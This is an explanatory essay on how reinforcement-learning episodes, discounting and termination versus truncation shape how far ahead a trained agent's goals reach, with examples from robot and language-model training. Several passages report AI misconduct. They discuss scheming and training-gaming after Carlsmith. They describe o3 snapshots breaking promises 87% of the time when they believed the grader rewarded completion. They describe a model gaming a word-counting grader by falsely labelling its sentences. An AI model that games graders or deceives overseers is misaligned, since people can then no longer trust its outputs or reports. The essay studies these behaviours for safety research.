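# Episodes in reinforcement learning and the time limits of a trained agent's goals

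## Reward, return and the policy update

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have used this method to train programs to play Atari games, and they now use it on language models. They usually divide the program's experience into episodes. An episode is a stretch of interaction, such as a game or a conversation, that training treats as one unit.

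Suppose a designer trains an agent to collect gold coins in a simulated world. The agent has ten minutes and earns a point for every coin it picks up. Then the world resets to a starting state and the agent tries again. After many rounds, it collects coins very well. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) is a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. It holds that such an agent could end up wanting either as many coins as it can get in ten minutes or as many as it can get over all time, even though training counted only ten minutes of coins. Only the second aim would give the agent a reason to care about what happens after the ten minutes end.

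The designer in this story knows when the world resets. Which consequences of an action the learning algorithm responds to is a separate question, and what the trained agent cares about is another. To keep these apart, we need to know what the algorithm does with a coin.

### From rewards to a return

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, sets the problem up as a loop between an agent and an environment. The environment is the world the agent acts in, here the rooms and the coins. At each step it is in some state (where the agent stands, which coins remain), and the agent picks an action, such as a step to the left. The rule by which the agent picks is its policy, written π. A policy usually gives probabilities: in this state, left with probability 0.5, right with probability 0.5. The environment then moves to a new state and sends out a reward,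 a single number. The whole record of states, actions and rewards from start to finish is a trajectory. (In harder problems the agent sees only part of the state, as in a maze where it sees only the corridor ahead. The update rules below are easier to follow without that complication.)

A single reward is a poor guide to whether an action was good, because the payoff may come later. Walking across an empty room earns nothing, yet it may be the only way to the chest. So the algorithms work with the return, the sum of rewards from a given action onward:

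G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + ...

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, an agent might pick up one coin, cross an empty room, and then open a chest with two coins in it, for rewards of 1, 0 and 2. With γ = 0.9, the return from the first step is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. From the second step it is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and from the third it is 2. Crossing the empty room earns no reward itself, but its return of 1.8 gives it credit for leading to the chest.

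The return for an action includes only the rewards that come after it, up to the end of the recorded episode. If the episode lasts ten minutes, a coin that the agent would have found in the eleventh minute is not included.

### Two ways to learn from it

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them is REINFORCE. The policy contains adjustable numbers, written θ (in a neural network, its weights). The agent plays through an episode, and then for each action it took the algorithm makes this change:

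θ ← θ + η γ^t G_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction to move θ to make action a_t more likely in state s_t. The return G_t sets how far to move in that direction, η is a small step size, and γ^t shrinks the steps for later actions (it equals 1 for the first action, where t = 0). The update therefore makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it.

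Suppose a policy has one adjustable number, θ, and the agent goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Initially θ = 0, so the agent goes left half the time. Suppose it goes left and the return is 2.62. The gradient is 0.5, so with η = 0.1, θ rises by 0.1 × 2.62 × 0.5 = 0.131, and the probability of going left next time rises from 0.500 to about 0.533. If the return had been half as large, θ would have risen half as much, and the probability would have reached about 0.516.

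REINFORCE credits each action only with rewards that came at or after it. Murphy's derivation starts by multiplying every action by every reward in the trajectory, then drops the terms that pair an action with an earlier reward, since an action cannot change a reward already received. In a world of coins, every return is zero or more, so plain REINFORCE never pushes an action's probability down. It only raises some probabilities more than others. In practice, engineers subtract a baseline, roughly the return they would have expected anyway, so that an action becomes more likely only when its return is above the baseline. With a baseline of 2, a return of 2.62 still makes going left more likely, while a return of 1 makes it less likely.

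Q-learning takes a different route. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. To behave, the agent looks up the estimates for its current state and takes the action with the highest one, apart from an occasional random action to keep exploring. After each step, which leads to a new state s′, the algorithm corrects the estimate:

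Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracket compares the old estimate with a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The algorithm uses its own estimate for everything after that reward, so the formula doesn't need a complete return.

Murphy works through a Q-learning example with a row of three squares, where stepping off the far end gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0. All estimates start at zero, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. In the first episode, the agent eventually steps off the end, and the estimate for that last step becomes 1. In the second, the estimate for the step into the last square becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, the estimate for the step before that becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The estimates have spread back to the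 start, one square per episode. Q-learning can therefore credit an action with a reward that was recorded only in a different episode. REINFORCE does not do this, because it updates from the rewards within a single trajectory.

### The same scheme with a language model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and is then trained with reinforcement learning. In its basic form, as Murphy describes it, the starting state is a prompt, the action is the whole response (a sequence of word-pieces called tokens), and the interaction ends when the response does. For a mathematics problem, a program can then score the response by comparing its final answer with the known one; for code, it can run tests. Where no such check exists, engineers often train a second model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and use its output as the reward.

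The update is related to REINFORCE. In a popular version called GRPO, the model answers the same prompt several times, often about eight, and the group's average score is the baseline. If two of eight answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43, which gives each right answer a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's weight, so the tokens in right answers become more likely, including any that did not contribute to the answer being right.

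### What the update leaves open

Writing on reinforcement learning often describes what the agent is trying to do. Murphy's overview, for example, states near the start that the agent's goal is to choose a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. This describes the problem the designer has set, but nothing in the formulas supports the larger claim that the trained agent has this goal. A policy trained with REINFORCE takes in a state and outputs action probabilities. The reward is used to update the policy, but the policy need not receive it as an input or represent it.

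The reward signal is the number the agent receives after an action, and the update rule is the procedure that uses those numbers to change the policy. Both are distinct from the agent's goal, if it has one, which is whatever it makes plans to bring about. Carlsmith speaks of goals only for systems that can be usefully described as making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, based on a model of the world. A capable language model working through a long task may well fit that description, but a table of values for three squares does not.

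The behaviour an update favours depends on more than the reward signal. Suppose an agent can take one coin now or two coins two steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later coins are worth 1.62 at the moment of choice, so the update favours waiting. With γ = 0.5, they are worth 0.5, so it favours taking the one coin now. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, describes a language model rewarded for both correct answers and correct format, such as putting the answer in a box, on problems it cannot yet solve. The format score climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero, because an update can strengthen only what the model sometimes produces, and the model produces boxed answers long before correct ones.

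Even if the reward is exactly what the designer wanted and the agent earns plenty of it, the agent's goal is still open. Carlsmith points out that reinforcement learning makes actions that lead to higher reward more likely, but we cannot infer from this which internal objectives, if any, produce those actions. In his example, an agent earns reward for gold coins in a world where coins are the only gold things. It might come to want gold coins or gold objects in general, and in that world both goals lead to the same behaviour and the same reward. If gold cupcakes were easier to reach than the coins, an agent that wanted gold objects in general would go for the cupcakes.

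In 2022 Langosco and colleagues described a similar case, in which an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level of a video game. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran to the right-hand end anyway. It had learned to go right, which during training was indistinguishable from going for the coin.

The ten-minute question has the same structure, with time in place of cupcakes. If the best way to get coins over all time is to begin by getting as many as possible in the first ten minutes, then an agent that wants coins without limit and an agent that wants only ten minutes' worth will act the same way and get the same reward, so training on that reward doesn't favor either one. They act differently only when getting more coins later means getting fewer now. For example, the agent might be able to spend its last two minutes digging a mine that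 starts producing coins in the eleventh minute. The agent with the unlimited goal digs, collects fewer coins within the ten minutes, and gets a lower return, so the update makes digging less likely. We can't tell from the formula whether the update does this by changing what the agent wants or only what it does about mines. If the training world has no mines, the update doesn't discourage digging at all.

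Reward is still relevant to an agent's goals. Carlsmith thinks it natural to give extra weight to the hypothesis that a model trained for reward will aim at something close to reward, since such an aim produces highly rewarded behaviour. A designer can also look for other goals by building situations in which following them earns less reward. That seems a fair reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but showing that it holds for a particular agent requires separate evidence.

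Carlsmith takes the terms "situational awareness" and "training-gaming" from a 2022 essay by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. An agent has situational awareness if it knows that it is a model in training and how that training works. Training-gaming means aiming at whatever training rewards because it is rewarded, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. In the coin world, a training-gamer aims at the score and collects coins because the scorer counts them.

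A model that pursues the approval of its grader (the automated process that scores its output) behaves the same as one that pursues the intended task whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, change what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of one model on different sets of invented documents. One set implies that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the company's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implies the reverse. They then give both copies a task that they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

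The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader wanted the task done, and 9% of the time when they implied that it wanted honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about the grader therefore affected behaviour far more later in training, at least on this task, though the strength of the trend varied across the coding tests in the same study. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can move a model towards aiming at reward, although the earlier snapshot shows that it isn't guaranteed to do so from the start. The measure deliberately groups models that want approval for its own sake with models that want it for some further purpose. Both would break the promise, even though the first kind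 might care only about its score on the current task and the second might have a purpose that lies years away.

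## How an episode ends: terminal states, time limits and discounting

An agent's training counted rewards over a definite stretch of time, whether the agent cares only about its current task or about something years away. That stretch need not end at a reset, such as the one that comes after ten minutes in the coin world. Some algorithms credit an action with reward that would have come after a reset, and a designer can make an algorithm stop counting at a point where nothing resets.

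### Episodic and continuing tasks

In the standard textbook definition, an episode begins in a starting state and runs until the environment reaches a terminal state, such as checkmate or the exit of a maze. The environment then resets to a starting state that is either always the same or drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Because the new start doesn't depend on how the last episode ended, a win and a loss in chess can share a single terminal state and differ only in their reward. Episodes usually vary in length, as in Murphy's example of a conversation with a chatbot. Murphy reserves the term "finite horizon problem" for episodes whose length is fixed and known in advance.

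Because episodes are independent of each other, an agent that maximizes its reward in each episode also maximizes its total reward over any given number of episodes. It gains nothing by sacrificing reward in one episode to improve the next.

Some tasks, called continuing tasks, never reach a terminal state. A controller that holds a chemical process at the right temperature runs indefinitely, and so does a robot with a long working life. A plain sum of rewards doesn't work for these tasks, because 1 point per step and 2 points per step both add up to infinity if the task never ends. Discounting makes the totals finite, so they can be compared. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a reward of 2 per step is worth 20.

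The discount factor γ also sets a rough horizon. Murphy interprets it as an assumption that the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.9, the interaction would then last about ten steps on average. If each step takes a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to about two seconds.

The other common measure for continuing tasks, the average reward per step over the long run, can rank options very differently from discounting. Suppose an agent can have either a single reward of 1,000 now or a permanent rise in its reward from 1 to 1.01 per step. Over unlimited time the single reward adds nothing to the average, so the average favours the rise, even if it takes years to arrive. Discounting with γ = 0.9 favours the single reward, because the rise is worth at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

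Whether a task is episodic or continuing is often up to the designer. In a classic exercise, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright, and the pole is reset to vertical after each fall. The designer can treat each attempt as an episode and give 1 point per step until the pole falls, or treat all the attempts as one continuing task, with discounting and a penalty of 1 for each fall. The best behaviour is the same in both versions, because keeping the pole up for as long as possible gives the highest return. In several of the cases below, the best behaviour depends on which version the designer chooses.

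### Ending the count with a zero

Theorists like to use one formula for both episodic and continuing tasks, so they usually add an imaginary absorbing state at the end of each episode. Every action in that state leads back to it and gives zero reward. An episode with rewards 1, 1, 1 becomes the endless sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, ..., which has the same sum. The drawback is that the agent can never leave the absorbing state, so the mathematics describes only a single episode. To begin another, the software has to move the agent to a new starting state, a step the mathematics leaves out.

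White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, gets rid of the imaginary state by giving each transition its own discount factor. The return becomes

G = r₁ + γ₁ r₂ + γ₁ γ₂ r₃ + γ₁ γ₂ γ₃ r₄ + ...

where γ₁ belongs to the first move, γ₂ to the second, and so on. If any one of these factors is 0, every later term disappears.

White's example is a chain of three states, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The agent starts in s₁ and can go left or right, and every step gives a reward of −1. Going right from s₃ completes the task and takes the agent back to s₁. White sets the discount factor to 0 for that move and 1 for every other, and only this zero marks the end of an episode. An agent that goes right three times has a return of −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which excludes the rewards from its next trip, although it carries on from s₁ as it would from any other state.

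The zero discount has to be attached to the move, not to the state the agent reaches. Suppose a designer attached it to s₁ instead. Stepping left from s₂ also leads to s₁, so turning back would end the count with a total penalty of 1, while finishing the task from s₂ would incur a penalty of 2. The best policy would therefore be to turn back. White shows the same failure in a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. When the zero discount was attached to being at the pickup platform with a passenger aboard, the taxi picked up the passenger and then kept returning to the platform forever, because each return cut off all further penalties.

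The taxi also shows what happens when a discount factor of 0 is in a sensible place but the task continues past it. Each step carries a penalty of 1 point, and turning adds a small penalty that doubles when a passenger is aboard. White first set the discount factor to 0 at the pickup. The best policy then made as few turns as possible on the way to the passenger, which left the taxi facing the wrong way and needing more of the heavily penalized turns afterwards. Its total was −8. When White raised the factor to 0.1, the taxi approached from a better direction and finished with −7.7. The difference is small, but the taxi drives on from where it is after the pickup, so only the zero had kept the later turns from affecting how it approached the passenger.

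*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for training robots under safety constraints that relies on a similar separation. When a robot violates a constraint, it keeps moving in the simulator, but the algorithm multiplies the discount factor by a number that shrinks as the violation gets worse. If that number is 0.1, all later rewards count for a tenth of what they otherwise would.

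### Termination and truncation

Designers also reset environments to help agents learn, even when the task isn't over. A simulated robot could walk forever, but agents that are never reset tend to learn badly. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained simulated robots without resets and found that some got stuck in poor positions for long periods, while others wandered ever further into unfamiliar ones. When the researchers added resets at random, with a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 per step, the robots generally learned much better policies.

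Software needs a way to record which kind of ending has occurred. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used open-source library that provides a standard connection between environments and learning algorithms. The library sends a termination signal when the agent reaches a state that ends the task, such as winning or crashing, and a separate truncation signal when the designer's time limit cuts short an episode that could have continued. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two.

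The difference matters to any algorithm that keeps an estimate of future reward. Let V(s′) be the estimated return from the next state s′ onward. After an action that earns reward r, the algorithm moves its estimate for the current state towards the target

r + γ (1 − d) V(s′)

where d is 1 if the episode has terminated and 0 otherwise. Using an estimate in place of rewards that haven't been observed is called bootstrapping, and Q-learning does it at every step. At a termination the second term vanishes, because no reward can follow. At a truncation d stays at 0, so the target includes the estimated value of the state in which the clock ran out. Plain REINFORCE has no such estimate to add, and every cut therefore works like a termination.

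Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car that must complete a set number of laps as fast as it can. If the finish counts as a termination, the agent should optimize for exactly that number of laps. It can cross the line at a speed and angle that would put it into the wall just after the episode ends. If the finish counts as a truncation, the training favours driving as though the race continued, so the car completes its laps a little more slowly but is safer at the end of them.

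In a simpler case, a machine gives the agent 1 point per step while it runs, and γ = 0.9. On the last step before the episode is cut off, the agent can take the usual 1 point and leave the machine running, or take 2 points and break it, so that it gives nothing more. After the cutoff, the environment resets and the agent gets a working machine either way.

If the algorithm treats the last step as a termination, it counts no reward after that step, so the agent learns to break the machine for a reward of 2 rather than leave it running for 1. If it treats the step as a truncation, it adds the discounted estimated value of the state at the cut. A running machine is worth 10, as in the sum above, so leaving it running is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A broken machine is worth 0, so breaking it is worth 2. The agent therefore learns to leave the machine running, although the resets are identical in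 both cases.

A third possibility is that the algorithm treats the reset as one more step and counts the next episode's rewards. The new machine is worth about 10 whichever action the agent took, so this adds the same amount to the value of each action.

| What counts after the last step | Leave it running | Break it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (termination) | 1 | 2 |
| The old machine, as if it had kept going (truncation) | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 |
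| The next episode, with a new machine | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 |

Truncation does not make an agent work for later episodes, because the calculation includes no reward from after the cut. The 10 points are a prediction about a future in which the old machine keeps running, and the reset prevents that future. An agent that did count the next episode would have a longer view in one sense, but it would still favour breaking the machine, because the reset repairs the damage.

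The result under truncation also depends on the discount factor. Leaving the machine running is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is more than 2 only if γ is above 0.5. With γ = 0.4 it is worth about 1.67, so the agent would break the machine under either rule.

### What the clock does to behaviour

The machine example assumes that the agent can tell when it has reached the last step. If it can't, it has no way to wait until then to break the machine. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) started from this problem, and its experiments did much to establish the distinction between the two kinds of ending. At the time, popular benchmarks imposed time limits and reported them to the algorithm as ordinary terminations.

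Their smallest example has two states. The agent starts in A, where each step it can stay for 0 points or jump to B for 1 point. It can't leave B, and it loses 1 point on every step after the jump. The best plan is to stay in A until the final step and then jump. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn this plan, but one that doesn't can at best stay in A, unless the episode is only one step long.

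In a second task, the agent moves around a grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1 point and standing still is free. Episodes start in a random cell and last at most three steps. The researchers trained three agents by Q-learning with γ = 0.99, and each learned a different policy:

- The standard agent treated the time limit as a termination and could not see the clock. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had no chance of getting there in time.
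- The second agent also treated the limit as a termination, but it could see the remaining time. It went to the nearest goal when it had enough steps left and otherwise stood still.
- The third could not see the clock and treated the limit as a truncation. It always headed for the goal worth 50.

The standard agent misjudges a cell's value because it averages over two cases. If it has steps left, the update bootstraps from the next cell, and if it has just used its last step, the update adds nothing. In cells that aren't next to a goal, the update bootstraps two-thirds of the time, according to Pardo and colleagues' formula. The agent values a cell next to the large goal at 50 − 1 = 49, and the next three cells outwards at about 31, 20 and 12. The last of these is four moves from the goal, but no episode lasts more than three. Its true value is 0, which the agent can get by standing still,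 but it sets off towards the goal and loses a point with every move.

The third agent estimates that a six-move walk to the large goal is worth about 42, far more than the 19 it could get by stepping into the adjacent small goal. It never made such a walk during training, because every episode ended after three steps. The agent could still learn this value because the value of the large goal spread outwards from one episode to the next, as in Murphy's row of squares, and bootstrapping at the time limit let it keep spreading.

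Pardo and colleagues then tested PPO, a policy-gradient method that also trains an estimate of future reward, on simulated robots. They first ran it on 19 standard control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input. Most of the tasks had a limit of 1,000 steps. On many of them, agents given the remaining time did better and learned more steadily, especially without discounting, where standard PPO often failed badly. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, agents given the remaining time and a limit of 300 steps learned to throw themselves forward just before the end. This "photo finish", as the researchers call it, gains some distance, but the robot would fall if the simulation ran any longer.

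That skill is useless for a robot that should keep going. The researchers therefore trained PPO on Hopper and on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, in episodes of 300 steps, but had the algorithm bootstrap from the robot's last state at the time limit, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping. They then tested the robots in runs of up to a million steps. The modified version clearly outperformed standard PPO, including a standard version trained with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. Even when training episodes lasted only 200 steps, the Hopper agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. In a third task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. The modified agent again did far better.

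An agent can succeed in a test run 5,000 times as long as its training episodes without looking nearly that far ahead. These agents trained with γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counted for 37% of its full value and a reward 1,000 steps ahead for less than 0.01%. A policy that reliably keeps a robot upright for the next few hundred steps, from whatever position it is in, will keep it upright for a million. The change in bookkeeping meant that training no longer treated step 300 as a real end, but it did not train the robot on consequences a million steps away. The experiments also don't show whether these small networks have anything worth calling a goal.

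Pardo and colleagues point out that bootstrapping also needs a reliable estimate of future reward, and they recommend varying the starting states so that short episodes still cover enough of the environment. The mine in the coin world, which produces nothing until the eleventh minute, shows why the estimate matters. If the algorithm treats the ten-minute limit as a truncation, training can reinforce digging, but only if the estimate is higher for a world with a new mine in it. If agents sometimes dig early, and those mines produce coins before the ten minutes are up, the estimate can come to reflect that. If no mine ever produces anything before a reset, the training data contain no reward from mines, and switching to truncation gives the algorithm no evidence in favour of digging.

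### Counting across the reset

Wan and colleagues tested the third line of the table on walking robots. Their environments reset whenever a robot was about to fall and deducted 10 points each time. They trained some agents to maximize reward only up to the next reset and others to include reward after it, then ran both for 10,000 steps. With an algorithm called SAC, a humanoid robot needed 1.4 resets on average if it had trained only up to the reset, and 163.5 if it had trained across resets. The robot trained across resets also collected more reward, about 8.0 points per step against 6.2.

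The researchers' explanation is that aggressive movement gains more reward than the occasional fall loses. An agent whose count stops at the reset loses all future reward when it falls, while an agent that keeps counting loses only 10 points and starts again. Episodes here still begin independently of one another, so the agent can't improve the next one, but it can make it start sooner. Over a fixed number of steps, that is enough to change the best policy.

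The pattern was common but not universal. HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot trained with the same algorithm, needed 0.3 resets when it counted reward across them and 6.7 when it did not. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty for a reset from 1 point to 100, the humanoid's resets fell from about 215 to about 2, while its reward per step, excluding the penalty, barely changed.

### The boundary in current software

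*Stochastic Decision Horizons* describes bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true terminal states, as now standard practice for algorithms that, like Q-learning, can learn from stored experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks the distinction between time limits and terminal states as the most consequential implementation detail in the field, ahead of several better-known refinements to the algorithms.

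Training software often stores many episodes end to end in one block of memory, so it has to handle the boundaries between them. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026), a library that computes returns and related quantities on graphics processors, sets the value of the next state to zero at a termination. At a truncation, the next state in memory belongs to the following episode, so the user has to supply an estimated value for the state in which the old episode stopped. If the block runs out in the middle of an episode, the library also uses an estimate for what comes next. Zehnder notes that PufferLib, a library built for very fast training, has a single "done" flag for each step and no way to supply such an estimate.

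Some designers avoid the estimate by running the simulation longer. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends each episode past its nominal limit until discounting makes the missing rewards negligible. With rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the rewards missing after k extra steps total at most 10 × 0.9^k after discounting, so 44 extra steps bring the error below 0.1.

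*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, names the opposite mistake, bootstrapping across a terminal state, as the most common bug in calculating returns. The agent then learns from imaginary rewards that come after the task ends. The bug is hard to notice because the program usually runs without an error message and the agent just learns less well.

It isn't always clear which treatment is correct. *ReBound* (2026), a study of fast driving, examines the common practice of ending an episode when the car hits something. If the collision counts as a termination, the algorithm estimates only the reward up to the first collision. When driving earns reward, a car that crashes therefore loses everything it would have earned afterwards, even if the designer set no penalty for crashing. A designer may want that for a car with people in it, but it greatly overstates the damage for a toy car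 that can back away from the wall and drive on.

A complete record of an agent's states, actions, rewards and resets therefore doesn't show how far ahead the agent learned to act. Training on the same record could produce an agent that breaks the machine or one that looks after it. To tell which, we would also need to know the discount factor, how the designer labelled each ending, and whether the algorithm bootstraps.

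## What counts as an episode in language-model training

In a survey of the field, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor to 1, and that nearly all methods learn from rewards actually received, without bootstrapping. A reward at the end of a long task therefore counts in full for the first step, and nothing after the last recorded reward counts. How far ahead consequences count depends mainly on how much of the model's activity the designer puts under one reward.

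### From one token to a long task

Designers draw that unit at very different sizes. These are the most common arrangements:

| Unit | What ends it | When reward arrives | Which choices share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The model's choice of that token | Normally not until the response ends | All tokens in the response |
| Response | The model's end token, or a length limit | Right after the response | All tokens in the response |
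| Turn | The end of one message or tool call | Often not until the whole exchange ends | All the model's turns |
| Conversation | The user, or a program playing the user | After each reply, or once at the end | One reply, or all of them |
| Long task with tools | The model submits its work or runs out of steps | When tests or a grader check the result | Every message and tool call |

The survey treats each token as an action, and the prompt plus everything written so far as the state. In Murphy's basic version, the whole response is one action. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, the two versions give the same return. If a right answer earns 1, the return is 1 at both the first token and the thousandth. An episode would be one token long only if each token had its own reward and the discount factor were 0.

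A discount factor slightly below 1 would make the model prefer short answers. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer that takes 100 tokens is worth 0.91 at its first token, and a correct answer that takes 1,000 tokens is worth 0.37. Yang and colleagues note that hardly anyone has tried this.

A language model ends its own response by producing a special end token, whereas the rules of chess determine when a game is over. An update that changes the model's other token choices can therefore also change how long its episodes last. If longer reasoning gets more answers right, training tends to make responses longer. One method for countering this, ThinkPrune, gives zero reward to any response over a length limit and lowers the limit from round to round, which treats the limit as a termination rather than a truncation.

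When a model uses tools, it writes a message or a search query, reads the result and writes again. The transcript contains a lot of text that the model didn't write. *CriticSearch* (2025), a method for training search agents, updates only on the tokens the model wrote and masks out the search results.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Outcomes to Actions* that when every turn gets the same final reward, a useless search in a successful run gets as much credit as the search that found the answer. The usual baseline does little to correct this because it estimates the chance of success from the starting point, and the real chance may be far higher after one good search. In their experiments, this mismatch could become severe as they allowed more turns. Their analysis shows that in extreme cases, updates are noisier with the baseline than without one.

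A designer can treat the same conversation as a single episode or as a series of episodes, one for each reply. If a grader scores each reply separately, the earlier exchange is only part of the prompt, and a reply gets no credit for its effect on later ones. A clarifying question might then score badly even if it leads to a much better answer on the next turn. If the grader instead scores the whole conversation once, at the end, training can reinforce the question.

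### Actions that share a reward

*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses models that pursue reward, or something close to it, at various scopes. In it, Alex Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. For a single scored response, this matches the usual definition. But because Mallen's definition doesn't depend on transcripts, one transcript can contain several episodes, and one episode can span several transcripts.

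A model that confesses is an example of the first. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) describes a method developed at OpenAI in which the model answers a request and then reports, in the same transcript, whether its answer complied. The report earns reward only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with a prescribed number of words. The grader was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the grader got worse at catching failures in the answers. The same grader scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

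By Mallen's definition, the answer and the confession are two episodes, and the method depends on keeping them separate. Suppose a passing answer earns a reward of 1 and a confession that the grader accepts as honest earns another 1. If the designer merged the episodes and let an admission of cheating cancel the answer's reward, a model that cheated would earn 1 by admitting it and 2 by denying it successfully. Merging the episodes without that penalty could favour blatant cheating, because the update would credit the answer with the confession's reward, and Barak and colleagues expect blatant, intentional misbehaviour to be the easiest kind to confess convincingly.

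For the second case, suppose three copies of a model each write one part of a program without reading the others' parts, and all three receive the score that the assembled program gets on its tests. Because the copies share a reward, their three transcripts form one episode.

The definition works best when reward arrives only once in an episode. Mallen acknowledges that "reward on the episode" has no clear meaning when rewards arrive at several points, because the update credits each action only with the rewards that come after it. Two actions in the same episode can therefore have different reward totals.

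### Siblings from the same prompt

It is harder to say what counts as an episode in group-relative training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative to PPO that needs fewer computing resources, because it replaces PPO's trained estimate of future reward with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that with enough data GRPO performs as well as an algorithm that already knows the true expected reward.

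Responses to the same prompt affect each other's updates. When two of eight answers were right, each right answer got a weight of +1.73. If a third had also been right, the average score would have been 0.375 and the weight only +1.29. The responses therefore seem to compete with each other.

With ordinary rewards, each response in a group is a separate episode, because the model samples each one independently and nothing in one response can change another's score. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the group average is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each response with the average of the others. Suppose two of eight responses are right, with right answers scoring 1 and wrong answers 0, so the group average is 0.25. For a right answer, the other seven average 1/7. The difference is 6/7, and multiplying by 7/8 gives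 0.75, the same as 1 − 0.25. A response can't influence the average of the others, so this baseline reduces noise without changing what the update favours on average.

That changes if the reward itself depends on the group. Models trained with reinforcement learning often settle on one way of answering, so designers add rewards for variety, and a response's score then depends on what its siblings wrote. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that the average update in such cases follows

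(effect on own reward) + α × (effect on siblings' rewards)

where α = −1/(K − 1) for GRPO with K responses per prompt. A negative α means that training penalizes a response for helping its siblings. Take two answers of equal quality, 0.8 each, and suppose that being different from each other triples the reward. Two different answers get 2.4 each and two identical ones get 0.8 each. In both cases each answer equals the group average, so GRPO gives it a weight of zero and the variety bonus has no effect at all.

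Gao and colleagues' alternative, Team-GRPO, sets α to +1, so each response gets full credit for its effect on the others' rewards. They tested GRPO and Team-GRPO on survey questions where the model's answers should match the spread of human opinion. With two samples per question, GRPO settled on the majority answer and raised the error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. So we can't tell from the reward alone whether responses to the same question belong to the same episode. Mallen's definition also has to depend on whether the update rule credits one action for its effect on another's reward.

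*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) goes further and scores only sets of responses. A set's score is the average reward of its responses multiplied by a measure of how varied their strategies are. Suppose a model writes three responses, where A and B are right and use the same strategy, while C is wrong and uses a different one. If the sets are pairs, and variety is 1 when the strategies differ and 0 when they match, then AB scores 0 and AC and BC score 0.5 each, for an average of 0.33. Each response gets the average advantage of the sets that contain it, which is +0.17 for C and −0.08 for A and B, so the update makes the wrong response more likely and both right ones less likely.

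That example is extreme, but the method is designed to have this kind of effect, because a promising strategy may fail many times before it works. On mathematics benchmarks, the researchers report gains of up to 20% in how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. The example also shows that units of shared reward can overlap, since A belongs to two sets.

### Tasks that outlast the context window

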